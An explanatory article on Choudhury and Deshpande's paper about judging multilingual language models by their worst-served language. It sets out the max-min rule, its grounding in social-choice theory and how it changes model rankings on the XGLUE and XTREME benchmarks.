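# Microsoft Research India on fairness between languages in multilingual language models

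## The problem of choosing between multilingual models

A multilingual model is a language model trained on text in many languages, often a hundred or more. Its quality varies between languages, and a new model that beats an older one in most languages often does worse in a few. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Monojit Choudhury and Amit Deshpande (2021) asked which of two such models should be considered better, and what idea of fairness between languages the answer depends on. Both worked at Microsoft Research India, the company's laboratory in Bangalore, and they presented the paper at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. They used only scores that other groups had already published, and worked out which principle each group had followed, usually without stating it, when it judged one model better than another.

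### Multilingual models and cross-lingual transfer

The models they considered date from 2019 and 2020. mBERT, Google's multilingual version of its BERT model, learned from Wikipedia in just over a hundred languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced Facebook's XLM-R, which learned from more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. In pre-training, the training program hides some of the words in a passage, and both models learn to predict them from the words around them. This needs only plain text, with no human labels. To make a model useful for a particular task, developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task.

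Labelled examples are expensive, and most languages have few or none, so developers use cross-lingual transfer. They fine-tune the model on examples in one language, called the pivot language and usually English, and then use it for the same task in all the others. Because one network with one shared vocabulary processes every language, part of what it learns about the task in English carries over to the other languages.

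Researchers measure how much carries over with benchmarks, the public test sets on which they compare models. XNLI, the most relevant here, covers a single task in 15 languages, which is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. It supplies training examples in English and test examples in all 15 languages. After fine-tuning on English alone, XLM-R answered 89.1% of the English test items correctly and 73.8% of the Urdu ones, its lowest score. mBERT scored 82.1% in English and 50.4% in Swahili, where guessing would get about a third right.

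Every multilingual model already involves a trade-off between languages before anyone compares it with another. Conneau and colleagues found that adding a few languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, especially for languages with little text, because they benefit from related languages. Beyond that point, the languages compete for the same parameters and accuracy falls. Going from 7 languages to 100 cut average XNLI accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%, an effect they called the curse of multilinguality. Developers also decide how often each language appears in training. In XLM-R, the chance of drawing a language is proportional to its amount of text raised to a power α. A language with a thousandth as much text as English appears a thousandth as often at α = 1, but about an eighth as often at α = 0.3. In the experiments, higher values of α gave better results for English and French, while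 lower values gave better results for Swahili and Urdu. The team chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall performance.

Large generative models have since replaced these systems for most uses. Models of the older type are still used for classification and search, where *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) treated XLM-R, then six years old, as the model to outperform.

### When neither model wins everywhere

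Choudhury and Deshpande use a hypothetical case to illustrate what they call the Multilingual Model Selection Problem. A researcher tests two multilingual models on XNLI and must decide which is better. Model A does better in 10 of the 15 languages, model B does better in 3, and they tie in 2. She could choose A because it does better in more languages, or she could compare averages, medians or geometric means, which may disagree with the count and with each other. For example, if A leads by half a point in each of its 10 languages and B leads by four points in each of its 3, A's leads total 5 points and B's total 12, so B has the higher average.

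In its general form, the problem has *m* tasks and *n* languages, and each model has a score for every pair of task and language. Model A's accuracy on task *i* in language *j* is a<sub>ij</sub>, and model B's is b<sub>ij</sub>. A model's full list of scores is its score profile (the paper's term is "performance vector"), and the model selection problem is to decide which of two profiles is better. The comparison ignores everything else about the models, such as their size or training, so the problem does not depend on the technology of 2020. It also arises when two companies each offer a set of single-language systems and a customer has to pick one company.

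One situation is easy. Model A Pareto-dominates model B if it scores at least as well on every task and language, and better on at least one. (The formal definition in the paper leaves out the second condition, so that two models with identical scores would dominate each other.) Take one task, two languages and three models:

| Model | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 60 | 72.5 |
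| B | 82 | 58 | 70.0 |
| C | 78 | 66 | 72.0 |

A dominates B, so nobody who cares only about accuracy has a reason to choose B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A scores 7 points higher in English and C scores 6 points higher in Swahili. A's average is half a point higher, but C has the higher lowest score, which is the test that Choudhury and Deshpande go on to recommend. Both A and C are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available model dominates them, so dominance can't settle the choice between them.

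Real profiles have dozens of entries, and a single entry in the other model's favor is enough to rule out dominance. Before 2021, other researchers had shown that in most cases no single model did best everywhere, and they advised withholding judgment until the models had been tested on more tasks and languages. Choudhury and Deshpande agreed that more testing was needed but thought a model that dominates all others was unlikely to appear soon. People who have to choose a model now need a rule that works with partial knowledge.

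They also treated the choice of rule as a question of fairness. Training on many languages at once slightly lowers performance on the languages with the most data. Researchers accept this loss because the models are meant to help low-resource languages, those with little digital text or labelled data. If the models are built for that purpose, the authors argued, the rule for ranking them ought to reflect it.

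### The laboratory's survey of language resources

The worry about low-resource languages had a source in the same laboratory, where a year earlier Choudhury and four colleagues had tried to measure how unequal the world's languages are in the data available for language technology. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing Dutch and Somali, which are fairly similar in size, with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers by the paper's count. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, two large collections of language data, held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali.

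The study places 2,485 languages on two scales, one for labelled data, measured by the number of datasets in the two catalogues, and one for unlabelled data, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counts as one unit whatever its size. The rationale is that adding up examples would be misleading, since translation needs millions of them and question answering about a hundred thousand. The languages are grouped into six classes, with names taken from racing.

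| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers (earlier table) | Speakers (revised table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labels | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 30 million | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 5.7 million | 300 million |
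| 3, Rising Stars | Much text, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 4, Underdogs | Very much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 2.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |

The language counts in this table are reliable, but the speaker counts are not, and two versions of them are in circulation. The earlier version must be wrong, because it gives class 2 a total of 5.7 million speakers, while the same paper gives 22 million for Amharic and 18 million for Swahili, both of which are in class 2. A January 2021 revision changed the speaker counts, but the text still puts class 0 at 15% of all speakers, which fits the earlier figures. The revised figures make it about 13%. In both versions, class 0, the bottom class, has 88% of the languages in the study and roughly one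 speaker in seven. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so several thousand more are missing from the table.

Research attention declines similarly across the classes. Joshi and colleagues ranked languages by how many papers at each major conference mention them, then computed a kind of average rank for each class. At ACL, the field's main conference, it was 3 for class 5 and 725 for class 0. Some of the gap comes from the measure itself, because class 0 has 2,191 languages and its average could not fall below about 265 even if they filled all the top places. But 725 is still nearly three times that minimum.

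Joshi and colleagues also had a more specific doubt about transfer, which was that a model may handle grammatical traits badly if they are rare or absent in its training data. Of 1,139 categories in a standard database of language structure, 549 appear only in languages from the three lower classes. In an earlier test of matching sentences across languages, the error rate was 60.7% from English to Amharic but 7.8% from English to Arabic, which is related to Amharic and has none of these traits. Arabic also has far more text than Amharic, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of data quantity.

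The important claim for the 2021 paper was about pre-training. Models such as mBERT had removed the need for labelled data in every language, and many researchers hoped this would narrow the gap. Joshi and colleagues agreed for languages with plenty of text, and called pre-training an "energy boost" for the Rising Stars. But they thought it would make the "poor poorer" in class 0, because those languages had virtually no text to train on and languages in higher classes would pull further ahead. Choudhury and Deshpande repeated the point more strongly, writing that multilingual models do nothing for 88% of languages and help, "if at all", only the 47 Hopefuls and Rising Stars.

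It is hard to dispute that a model cannot learn a language without text, but it is less clear that 88% of languages have none, because the study used Wikipedia as its measure of text, and a language can have web pages without having an encyclopedia. Marone and colleagues trained mmBERT on all 1,833 languages in a large public collection of web pages. Only 294 languages are above class 0 in the 2020 table, so most of the 1,833 must come from class 0 or from outside the table. The team added more than 1,700 of them only in the last and shortest phase of training, and found that this roughly doubled performance on such languages. These languages have less text than larger ones, and it is of lower quality, so the inequality that Joshi and colleagues described largely remains. But pre-training can now reach many more languages than their classification suggested.

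### How researchers had been choosing

Choudhury and Deshpande then looked at how the builders of multilingual models had dealt with this problem. Researchers claimed dominance where they could. The paper reports that on XNLI, XLM dominated mBERT, a later model called Unicoder dominated XLM, and XLM-R dominated Unicoder.

The middle claim is wrong. In the scores that Conneau and colleagues published for the three models, with fine-tuning on English, Unicoder beats the 15-language version of XLM in 10 languages, loses in Bulgarian, Chinese, Hindi and Urdu, and ties in German. This is very close to the hypothetical case on the paper's first page. Unicoder has the higher average (75.4 against 75.1), but XLM has the higher minimum (67.3 against 66.7, both in Urdu). With fine-tuning on translated examples in all 15 languages, Unicoder comes closer to matching the claim but still loses in Vietnamese.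 The error doesn't weaken the argument and, if anything, suggests that the problem is more common than the paper implies.

When no model dominated the others, researchers reported the plain average over languages and named the model with the highest one. Choudhury and Deshpande found this in work on translation, parsing and linking names to database entries, and in comparisons of general-purpose models. They found nobody who weighted the languages differently, presumably because weights are hard to determine and justify, and nobody who formally defended equal weights. A researcher who ranks models by the plain average still gives every language the same weight, and so accepts that a point gained in French makes up for a point lost in Urdu. Choudhury and Deshpande discussed a handful of well-known papers rather than surveying the field, so their evidence shows that leading groups had this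 habit but not how widespread it was.

The problem has persisted. Marone and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mmBERT improves on XLM-R "across the board". On XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests, the base version of mmBERT has a higher average than the base version of XLM-R, 72.8 against 70.4, but scores lower on two of the eight tasks, recognising names and tagging parts of speech. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), the ranking depends on which languages are included in the average. A new compact model scores 67.8 over the 26 XTREME languages it was trained on, against 67.3 for Multilingual MiniLM, an older and larger model. Over all the XTREME languages, 16 of which were not in its training data, the new model scores lower, 62.7 against 66.4.

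## The argument for judging a model by its worst-served language

Choudhury and Deshpande took two propositions from economics to find what could justify the plain average or any other rule. One concerns what a weighted average can be used to decide. The other derives the max-min rule, which is to choose the model whose lowest score is highest. They claimed no new mathematics, so the argument depends on whether its premises suit language models.

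### What a weighted average can settle

Proposition 1 assumes that any two models can be blended in any proportion. The paper calls this non-polarization and justifies it with a thought experiment in which a server answers each query with model A with probability *p* and with model B otherwise. The server's expected scores would then lie on the straight line between the two models' score profiles. If such mixing is possible, a model is Pareto-optimal if and only if it has the highest weighted average score for some set of non-negative weights.

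Adding a model D (81 in English, 62.5 in Swahili) to models A (85 and 60) and C (78 and 66) from the earlier example shows why mixing matters. Neither A nor C dominates D, yet no weights put D first, because it beats A only if English has less than about 38% of the weight and beats C only if English has more than about 54%. Mixing rules D out, because a server that uses A for three queries in seven and C for the rest scores 81 and 63.4, matching D in English and beating it in Swahili.

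The statement needs a small correction when some weights are zero. If English has all the weight, the profiles (85, 60) and (85, 40) tie for first, although the first profile dominates the second. The equivalence holds if "Pareto-optimal" means only that no other model is better in every language, which is one of the paper's two wordings.

Proposition 1 does not specify the weights. A beats C whenever English has more than 6/13 of the weight, about 46%, so A wins with equal weights, but C wins if the weights shift slightly towards Swahili. Choudhury and Deshpande concluded that a weighted average is justified only if there are good reasons for the weights, such as the difficulty and usefulness of each task. They added that the right weights may change once a model is in use.

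### How the max-min rule follows

Proposition 2 restates a theorem that Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick each published in 1976, in the form that Menahem Yaari gave it in 1981. Apart from mixing, it has four premises:

- Pareto efficiency: a model that dominates another is better.
- The least difference principle: suppose two models differ in only two scores. If the second model has a higher score where the first was lower, and a lower score where the first was higher, and the order of the two scores stays the same, the second model is better.
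- Permutation: it makes no difference which language holds which score.
- Common rescaling: applying the same increasing function to every score of both models does not change which is better.

The conclusion is that an optimal model's lowest score across languages must be as high as possible. Choudhury and Deshpande cited the theorem without proving it, but the core of the proof is short. The example below follows the construction that Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) used for a closely related result in *A characterization of maximin*. It compares a model that scores (40, 90, 95) in three languages with one that scores (45, 50, 48).

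| Profile | Why it is better than the profile above it |
|---|---|
| (40, 90, 95) | Starting point, average 75 |
| (41, 96, 96) | Higher in every language |
| (42, 44, 96) | Least difference: the first language gains 1 point, the second loses 52 |
| (43, 44, 44) | Least difference: the first language gains 1 point, the third loses 52 |
| (45, 50, 48) | Higher in every language, average 47.7 |

Anyone who accepts each step must prefer the last profile to the first, even though the last profile's average is 27 points lower. The profiles in between need not belong to real models, because the argument requires only a consistent ranking of every profile a model could conceivably have.

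The table uses only two of the premises. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) pointed out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that the theorem does not need an invariance condition such as common rescaling. Permutation matters only when the lowest scores tie, and mixing plays no part. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the least difference principle, which covers only two scores at a time but settles comparisons across any number of languages. Hammond (1979) proved more generally, in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, that under broad conditions a principle of fairness for conflicts between two people, with everyone else indifferent, extends to the whole society.

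### A one-point gain for a 49-point loss

Choudhury and Deshpande described the least difference principle as narrowing the gap between unequal scores, but it doesn't limit how much the better-served language can lose. It ranks (40, 41) above (39, 90), so a one-point gain in the worse-served language outweighs a 49-point loss in the other. Economists usually call the condition Hammond equity, and d'Aspremont and Gevers called it "extremist".

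The principle does not always reduce inequality either. Bosmans and Ooghe compared (10, 100, 1000, 1000) with (11, 11, 1000, 1000). The principle favours the second distribution, which is more unequal by several standard measures, including the Gini coefficient. They then tried a weaker premise that applies only when one individual is worst off and all the others are equally well off. The changes it favours always reduce inequality. Combined with permutation, a weak form of Pareto efficiency and a continuity condition, the weaker premise still leads to max-min, because it too allows a loss of any size in exchange for a gain of any size.

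The best-known objection to max-min as a moral principle concerns this feature and comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose earlier work the 2021 paper cites for Proposition 1. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi imagined two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under max-min, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, even though it would do the other patient far more good. Harsanyi was troubled most by the absolute priority this gives the worst-off person, whose smallest interest overrides the greatest interests of everyone else, however many they are.

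Harsanyi was criticizing John Rawls, the philosopher who made the principle famous. Rawls replied that the principle was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi seems right in his answer that the example doesn't depend on scale, since a health service faces the same choice with several hundred thousand patients.

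Rawls had a better reply to a similar objection. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), the edition that Choudhury and Deshpande cite, he considered the objection that a billion-dollar gain for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise in practice. His principle operates alongside equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and he argued that in a society with those institutions, the better-off gain only in ways that also help the worst-off.

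That reply is hard to apply to language models. Nothing comparable restricts the scores of two existing models, and languages can compete for the same parameters, so a small gain in one may well come with a large loss in another. A supporter of max-min must either show that extreme cases are rare among real models or accept the 49-point loss. Harsanyi did think the rule was a good approximation for problems such as income taxation, because it requires less information about how much each person gains. A developer who can't justify a set of weights for a hundred languages might adopt it for the same reason.

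### Whether the scores are comparable

Bosmans and Ooghe report that Hammond later defended the principle differently, arguing that it is demanding only if the sizes of gains and losses can be compared between individuals. If a point in one language has no fixed relation to a point in another, a 49-point loss in one cannot meaningfully be called larger than a one-point gain in the other.

Under the common-rescaling premise, applying the same increasing function to every score should not change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has accuracies of 0.90 and 0.40 in two languages, and a second has 0.64 in both. The first has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.64. If we take the square root of every score, the first model has about 0.95 and 0.63 and the second has 0.80 in both, so the second now has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.79. Max-min compares the models' lowest scores, which are 0.40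 and 0.64 before the change and 0.63 and 0.80 after it, so it selects the second model both times.

The premise is that a change in testing that affects all scores in a similar way should not change the ranking. The paper explains this as a consequence of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the two conditions are different, and d'Aspremont and Gevers listed them separately. Independence means that the ranking of two models depends only on their own scores. The average rule satisfies independence but fails the rescaling test.

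Common rescaling is a strong premise. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that only two rules satisfy it along with independence, permutation, Pareto efficiency and the condition that individuals for whom all the options are equally good should not affect the choice. The first is leximin, which is max-min with ties broken by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. The second is leximax, which works the same way but starts from the highest score. So someone who finds the least difference principle too extreme, but accepts that only the order of scores matters, can avoid it only by always favouring the best-served language.

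There is good reason to reject the premise for accuracy, which is the share of test items a model answers correctly. If each language has the same number of items, a percentage point is the same number of correct answers in every language. A point is still meaningful, though it may not be equally useful to everyone who relies on the model.

Max-min also requires comparing score levels between languages, whereas the average rule only requires comparing gains. Suppose an easier Swahili test raised the Swahili scores of both A and C by 30 points, giving A (85, 90) and C (78, 96). A would still lead by half a point on average, but the max-min choice would switch from C to A because English would now be the lowest score for both. d'Aspremont and Gevers traced the whole disagreement between the average rule and leximin to this difference between comparing gains and comparing levels.

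Scores are fairly comparable between languages within a task such as XNLI, where every language has translations of the same items and guessing earns the same score. Comparisons between tasks are doubtful. Accuracy of 60% on a two-way choice is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while 50% on a three-way choice is a quarter of the way. The two-way task is therefore the worse served after correcting for chance, even though its raw score is higher. Rescaling all scores in the same way doesn't solve this, because the correction is different for each task.

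Choudhury and Deshpande wrote that averages across tasks are seldom meaningful because tasks differ so much in difficulty and range of scores. The same objection applies to a minimum across tasks, yet Proposition 2 takes the minimum over every pair of task and language. The max-min rule is easier to defend when applied to one task at a time.

### Max-min as protection against unknown weights

Choudhury and Deshpande also had an argument for people who prefer weighted averages but don't know the right weights. In the notation for a single task, where *a<sub>j</sub>* is a model's score in language *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that language's weight, it rests on this equality:

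max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>w</sub> Σ *w<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>a</sub> Σ *w<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*

On the left, a developer picks a model and an opponent then picks the weights that minimize its average score. The opponent puts all the weight on the model's lowest score, so the developer's best choice is the max-min model. On the right, the opponent first fixes the weights, which the paper calls the robust weights, and the developer responds with the model that does best under them. By a standard theorem, the two sides are equal if mixing is possible.

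Two new models, A and B, score (90, 50) and (50, 80) in two languages. A server that uses A for three queries in seven and B for the rest scores about 67 in both languages, which is the highest minimum any mix can reach. The robust weights are 3/7 for the first language and 4/7 for the second, and the best weighted average under them is also about 67, but A alone and B alone reach that average too. A developer who looked for the highest average under these weights could therefore choose A, whose lowest score is 50. The equality concerns the guaranteed value and doesn't by itself identify the max-min model.

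Without mixing, the guarantee falls to 50, the lowest score of both models, but the right-hand side stays at 67, so the two sides are no longer equal.

A developer who can run both models can usually do better than mixing by sending each query to the model that is better in its language. This gives (90, 80), which dominates every mix and removes the dilemma. Choudhury and Deshpande's case of a customer choosing between whole suppliers is a fair answer to this, and so is a device with room for only one model. But that customer usually can't mix suppliers query by query either, so the dilemma persists largely where the equality is unavailable. The derivation of max-min from the least difference principle still holds, since it did not rely on mixing.

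The argument also assumes that the weights could take any values, including zero for every language but one. In the paper, a developer can use knowledge of the field to restrict the weights, which can change the result. In the earlier choice between (85, 60) and (78, 66), suppose the developer is sure that English deserves at least half the weight. The first model's lowest possible average is then 72.5 and the second's is 72, so a cautious developer would choose the first, which max-min rejects.

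Uncertainty by itself does not favour max-min either. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi assumed that they would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone and so would choose the highest average, while Rawls ruled out such probabilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argued that they disagreed about moral ideals, not the technicalities of decision theory. Rawls himself, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), wrote that max-min as a standard of fairness and max-min as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things". He thought the rule for uncertain choices reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.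 Developers seldom meet these conditions, because they usually know something about how people will use a model and care about improvements well above the minimum.

### Max-min and equal performance

Max-min is easy to confuse with the equal-performance rule, which treats the model whose scores differ least between languages as the fairest. If one model scores 50, 50 and 50 in three languages and another scores 60, 70 and 90, the equal-performance rule selects the first, although the second is better in every language. Max-min selects the second because its lowest score is higher, despite the 30-point gap between its best and worst languages. Choudhury and Deshpande called equal accuracy a "desirable long-term goal" but declined to use it for choosing models, because doing so could mean picking a worse model overall while languages have such unequal amounts of data.

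Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, credit Choudhury and Deshpande with the term "linguistic fairness" and define it as zero variance in a model's loss across languages. This definition has some basis in the 2021 paper, which discusses equal accuracy as an ideal but recommends max-min for choosing a model. Rust and Søgaard wanted to know whether a model can be fair between languages and also protect the privacy of its training data. Zero variance suits that question because a single model either has it or lacks it, whereas max-min only ranks models against each other. They also note that a model that answers at random meets both requirements, so a model can treat languages equally and still perform badly.

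Plain max-min treats (40, 60) and (40, 90) as equally good, although the second dominates the first. Leximin corrects this, and the paper recommends it as the more general form of the rule. However, leximin is sensitive to small errors. If the second model's lowest score fell from 40 to 39.9, leximin would rank (40, 60) higher, despite a 30-point difference in the other language.

### Rawls's principle and priority for the worse-off

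Choudhury and Deshpande call max-min "Rawlsian", a common but loose label. Rawls became famous among economists through a reading of his difference principle as a ranking of allocations by the max-min criterion, as Mongin and Pivato (2021) describe in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*. Rawls's principle covers income, wealth and positions of responsibility, and it applies to the basic institutions of a society that already secures equal liberties and fair opportunity. He deliberately avoided calling it "maximin". Choudhury and Deshpande's "least difference principle" is Hammond's condition on pairs of scores, not Rawls's principle.

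Rawls's justification also differs from Choudhury and Deshpande's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls argued mainly from reciprocity, the idea that people who contribute to a shared economy should not gain at the expense of its least advantaged members. Choudhury and Deshpande make no equivalent argument for languages, so their case for max-min depends on the formal premises.

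Their other label, "prioritarian", usually has a weaker meaning in philosophy. A prioritarian holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but not that the worst-off always come first. One such rule averages the square roots of the scores. Unlike the plain average, it ranks (0.64, 0.64) above (0.90, 0.40), and unlike max-min, it ranks (0.39, 0.90) above (0.40, 0.41). Another compromise combines the average with the minimum. *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* (Bossert and Kamaga, 2018) derives this family of rules from axioms. The table includes a version that weights the average and the minimum equally.

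| Choice | Average | Max-min | Leximin | Equal performance | Half average, half minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (85, 60) or (78, 66) | (85, 60) | (78, 66) | (78, 66) | (78, 66) | (78, 66) |
| (39, 90) or (40, 41) | (39, 90) | (40, 41) | (40, 41) | (40, 41) | (39, 90) |
| (40, 60) or (40, 90) | (40, 90) | Tie | (40, 90) | (40, 60) | (40, 90) |
| (50, 50, 50) or (60, 70, 90) | (60, 70, 90) | (60, 70, 90) | (60, 70, 90) | (50, 50, 50) | (60, 70, 90) |

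The mixed rule favours the worse-served language when doing so lowers average accuracy by half a point, but not when it lowers it by 24 points. Somebody still has to decide how much the minimum should count, and max-min was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

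## What the max-min rule changes on real benchmarks

Choudhury and Deshpande tried their rule on published results from the XGLUE and XTREME benchmarks. It changed little on XGLUE, but on three of nine XTREME tasks it selected a different model from the one with the best average.

### XGLUE and the choice of pivot language

In *XGLUE*, Liang, Duan and colleagues (2020) tested models on 11 tasks in 19 languages, with training examples in English only. They compared mBERT and the smaller version of XLM-R with a new version of Unicoder, made by training XLM-R further. Choudhury and Deshpande tabulated nine of the tasks, leaving out two in which the model generates text. Unicoder has the highest average on seven of the nine tasks and the highest minimum on a different set of seven.

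The two rules lead to different choices of model on two tasks, both by small margins. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, XLM-R has the higher average (79.8 against 79.6) and Unicoder the higher minimum (56.3 against 55.2). In ranking web pages, Unicoder has the higher average (73.9 against 73.5), but mBERT's minimum is a tenth of a point higher. Choudhury and Deshpande also took the minimum over all nine tasks, which again favours Unicoder. But every model has its lowest score in part-of-speech tagging, so the other eight tasks don't affect the result.

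The published scores already depend on the average rule, because Liang and colleagues tested the model in all languages after each round of fine-tuning and kept the version with the best average. A developer who preferred max-min might have kept other versions, so reranking the published scores shows only part of what max-min would change.

The max-min rule also changes which pivot language is best. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their model for XNLI on one language at a time, Spanish, Greek and Turkish tied for the best average, ahead of English. Under max-min, Turkish is the best of those three, but Swahili is the best pivot overall. Swahili has the lowest accuracy under most pivots, so it probably ranks first because training on Swahili examples raises that lowest score.

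### Three switches on XTREME

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) covers nine tasks and 40 languages. It compares mBERT, XLM, the large version of XLM-R, and MMTE, which is part of a translation system trained on 103 languages and has less than a quarter of XLM-R's parameters. XLM-R has the highest average on every task. On five tasks it dominates the other models, so the two rules must agree. The rules could disagree on the other four. Max-min still picks XLM-R on one of these, matching sentences with their translations, but picks MMTE on the other three.

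| Task | XLM-R: average, lowest | MMTE: average, lowest | Average lost | Minimum gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 72.6, 15.9 | 72.3, 43.1 | 0.3 | 27.2 |
| TyDiQA (finding answers in a passage) | 65.1, 31.9 | 58.1, 49.9 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Entity recognition (marking names) | 65.4, 1.3 | 58.3, 3.9 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

In tagging, the switch lowers the average by only 0.3 points and raises the minimum by much more. (The averages in Hu and colleagues' table are 73.8 and 73.5, but the difference is the same.) In TyDiQA, both the loss in the average and the gain in the minimum are substantial. In entity recognition, the average would fall by 7 points, and the one language that the switch helps would still fail almost completely. The compromise rule that counts the average and the minimum equally would accept the first two switches and reject the third.

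Max-min also ranks MMTE against mBERT, and their minimums are close on all three tasks. In entity recognition, MMTE ranks higher because its minimum is 0.3 points higher, although mBERT's average is 3.9 points higher.

### Which languages set the minimum

In entity recognition, all four models score lowest on Thai, each below 4. In TyDiQA, XLM-R and MMTE both score lowest on Korean. XLM-R's 15.9 in tagging is probably its Japanese score. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) reports that XLM-R usually beats mBERT in tagging and entity recognition but trails it by up to 20 points in Chinese and Japanese.

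Word segmentation explains much of this. Thai, Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, yet both tasks require a label for each word or name. The result depends on how the test data divides a sentence into words and how the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads, divides it again. The 2022 study found that XLM-R's tokenizer breaks up Chinese and Japanese far more than mBERT's does, while the two are similar for most other languages. Some systems then use only part of each word. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019), an earlier test of MMTE, tagged each word from its first piece alone.

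An unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R does well in the same languages on tasks that don't involve labelling words. It answers 77.4% of the Thai items in XNLI correctly and scores 74.2 in Thai on XQuAD, another question-answering test. In Japanese it recognises paraphrases with 78.7% accuracy.

Korean is harder to explain, since it does put spaces between words and XLM-R has the best Korean score of the four models in entity recognition. On TyDiQA, XLM-R gives exactly the right Korean answer only 10.9% of the time, against 50.0% for mBERT. Its score of 31.9 is higher because it includes partial credit for overlapping words, so many of its answers may start or end in the wrong place. The software may also be part of the cause. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT for question answering with one program and XLM and XLM-R with another, and both XLM and XLM-R do badly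 in Korean. A low score like this may therefore come from a processing fault rather than a poor grasp of Korean.

### How one score can decide the choice

XLM-R beats MMTE by 3 to 17 points in all eight TyDiQA languages other than Korean. Without Korean, it would also have the highest minimum of the four models, so Korean alone decides the max-min choice. The 18-point gap in Korean is too large to blame on chance, since even the smallest TyDiQA test set has over 300 questions, but it could still come from a processing fault, which more questions would not correct.

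In entity recognition, removing Thai changes the choice again. The lowest remaining scores are 29.0 for mBERT (Japanese), 28.9 for MMTE (Chinese) and 23.2 for XLM-R (Japanese), so max-min would now select mBERT by a tenth of a point, a difference too small to be stable. *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (2020) reports other entity-recognition scores for XLM-R, apparently from the development data rather than the test data. The average is 2.6 points lower than in XTREME, but the Japanese score is 7.6 points lower and the Chinese score is 9.5 points lower.

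Hu and colleagues warned that scores on four of their tasks cannot be compared directly between languages, because each language has different test items. All three switches to MMTE happened on those tasks. On the three tasks with professionally translated test sets, where comparisons between languages are safest, XLM-R dominates and the choice of rule makes no difference.

A benchmark can also make every model look fair by leaving out the languages that would set the minimum. *XTREME-R* (2021), a successor to XTREME, describes XGLUE's languages as fewer and less varied than XTREME's. XGLUE tests entity recognition only in English, German, Spanish and Dutch, where the smaller XLM-R has a minimum of 70.4. The larger XLM-R's minimum of 1.3 comes from 40 languages and a different dataset.

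Choudhury and Deshpande anticipated some of this. They advised researchers to examine languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and to decide whether to include them on practical grounds, such as the reliability of the test set. This is sensible, but they did not do it for their own XTREME table, where it could have reversed two of the three switches. The advice also leaves researchers a lot of discretion, because the worst-served language will often look like an outlier, and someone who has already seen the scores can choose the winner by deciding whether to keep that language. It would be safer to decide on exclusions before seeing the scores, based only on the quality of the test data.

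### The recommendations and current practice

The paper's main recommendation was that researchers comparing multilingual models should state which principle of fairness or efficiency they follow. Those who favour averages should choose a dominant model if there is one, and otherwise the model with the highest average, weighted or not, using max-min to break ties. They may treat "sufficiently close" averages as tied, so even they could choose MMTE for tagging. Those who give priority to the worst-served languages should use max-min or leximin. The authors also asked for alternative leaderboards, since XTREME's leaderboard ranked models by average performance.

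Reporting habits have changed little. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes the dominant format as accuracy for each language and an unweighted mean. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) found that many benchmarks publish only averages over languages, which makes the max-min choice impossible to work out. Both studies cite the 2021 paper for the problem of choosing between models, but they developed ways to measure and explain disparity rather than ranking models by their minimum score.

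### Measuring disparity

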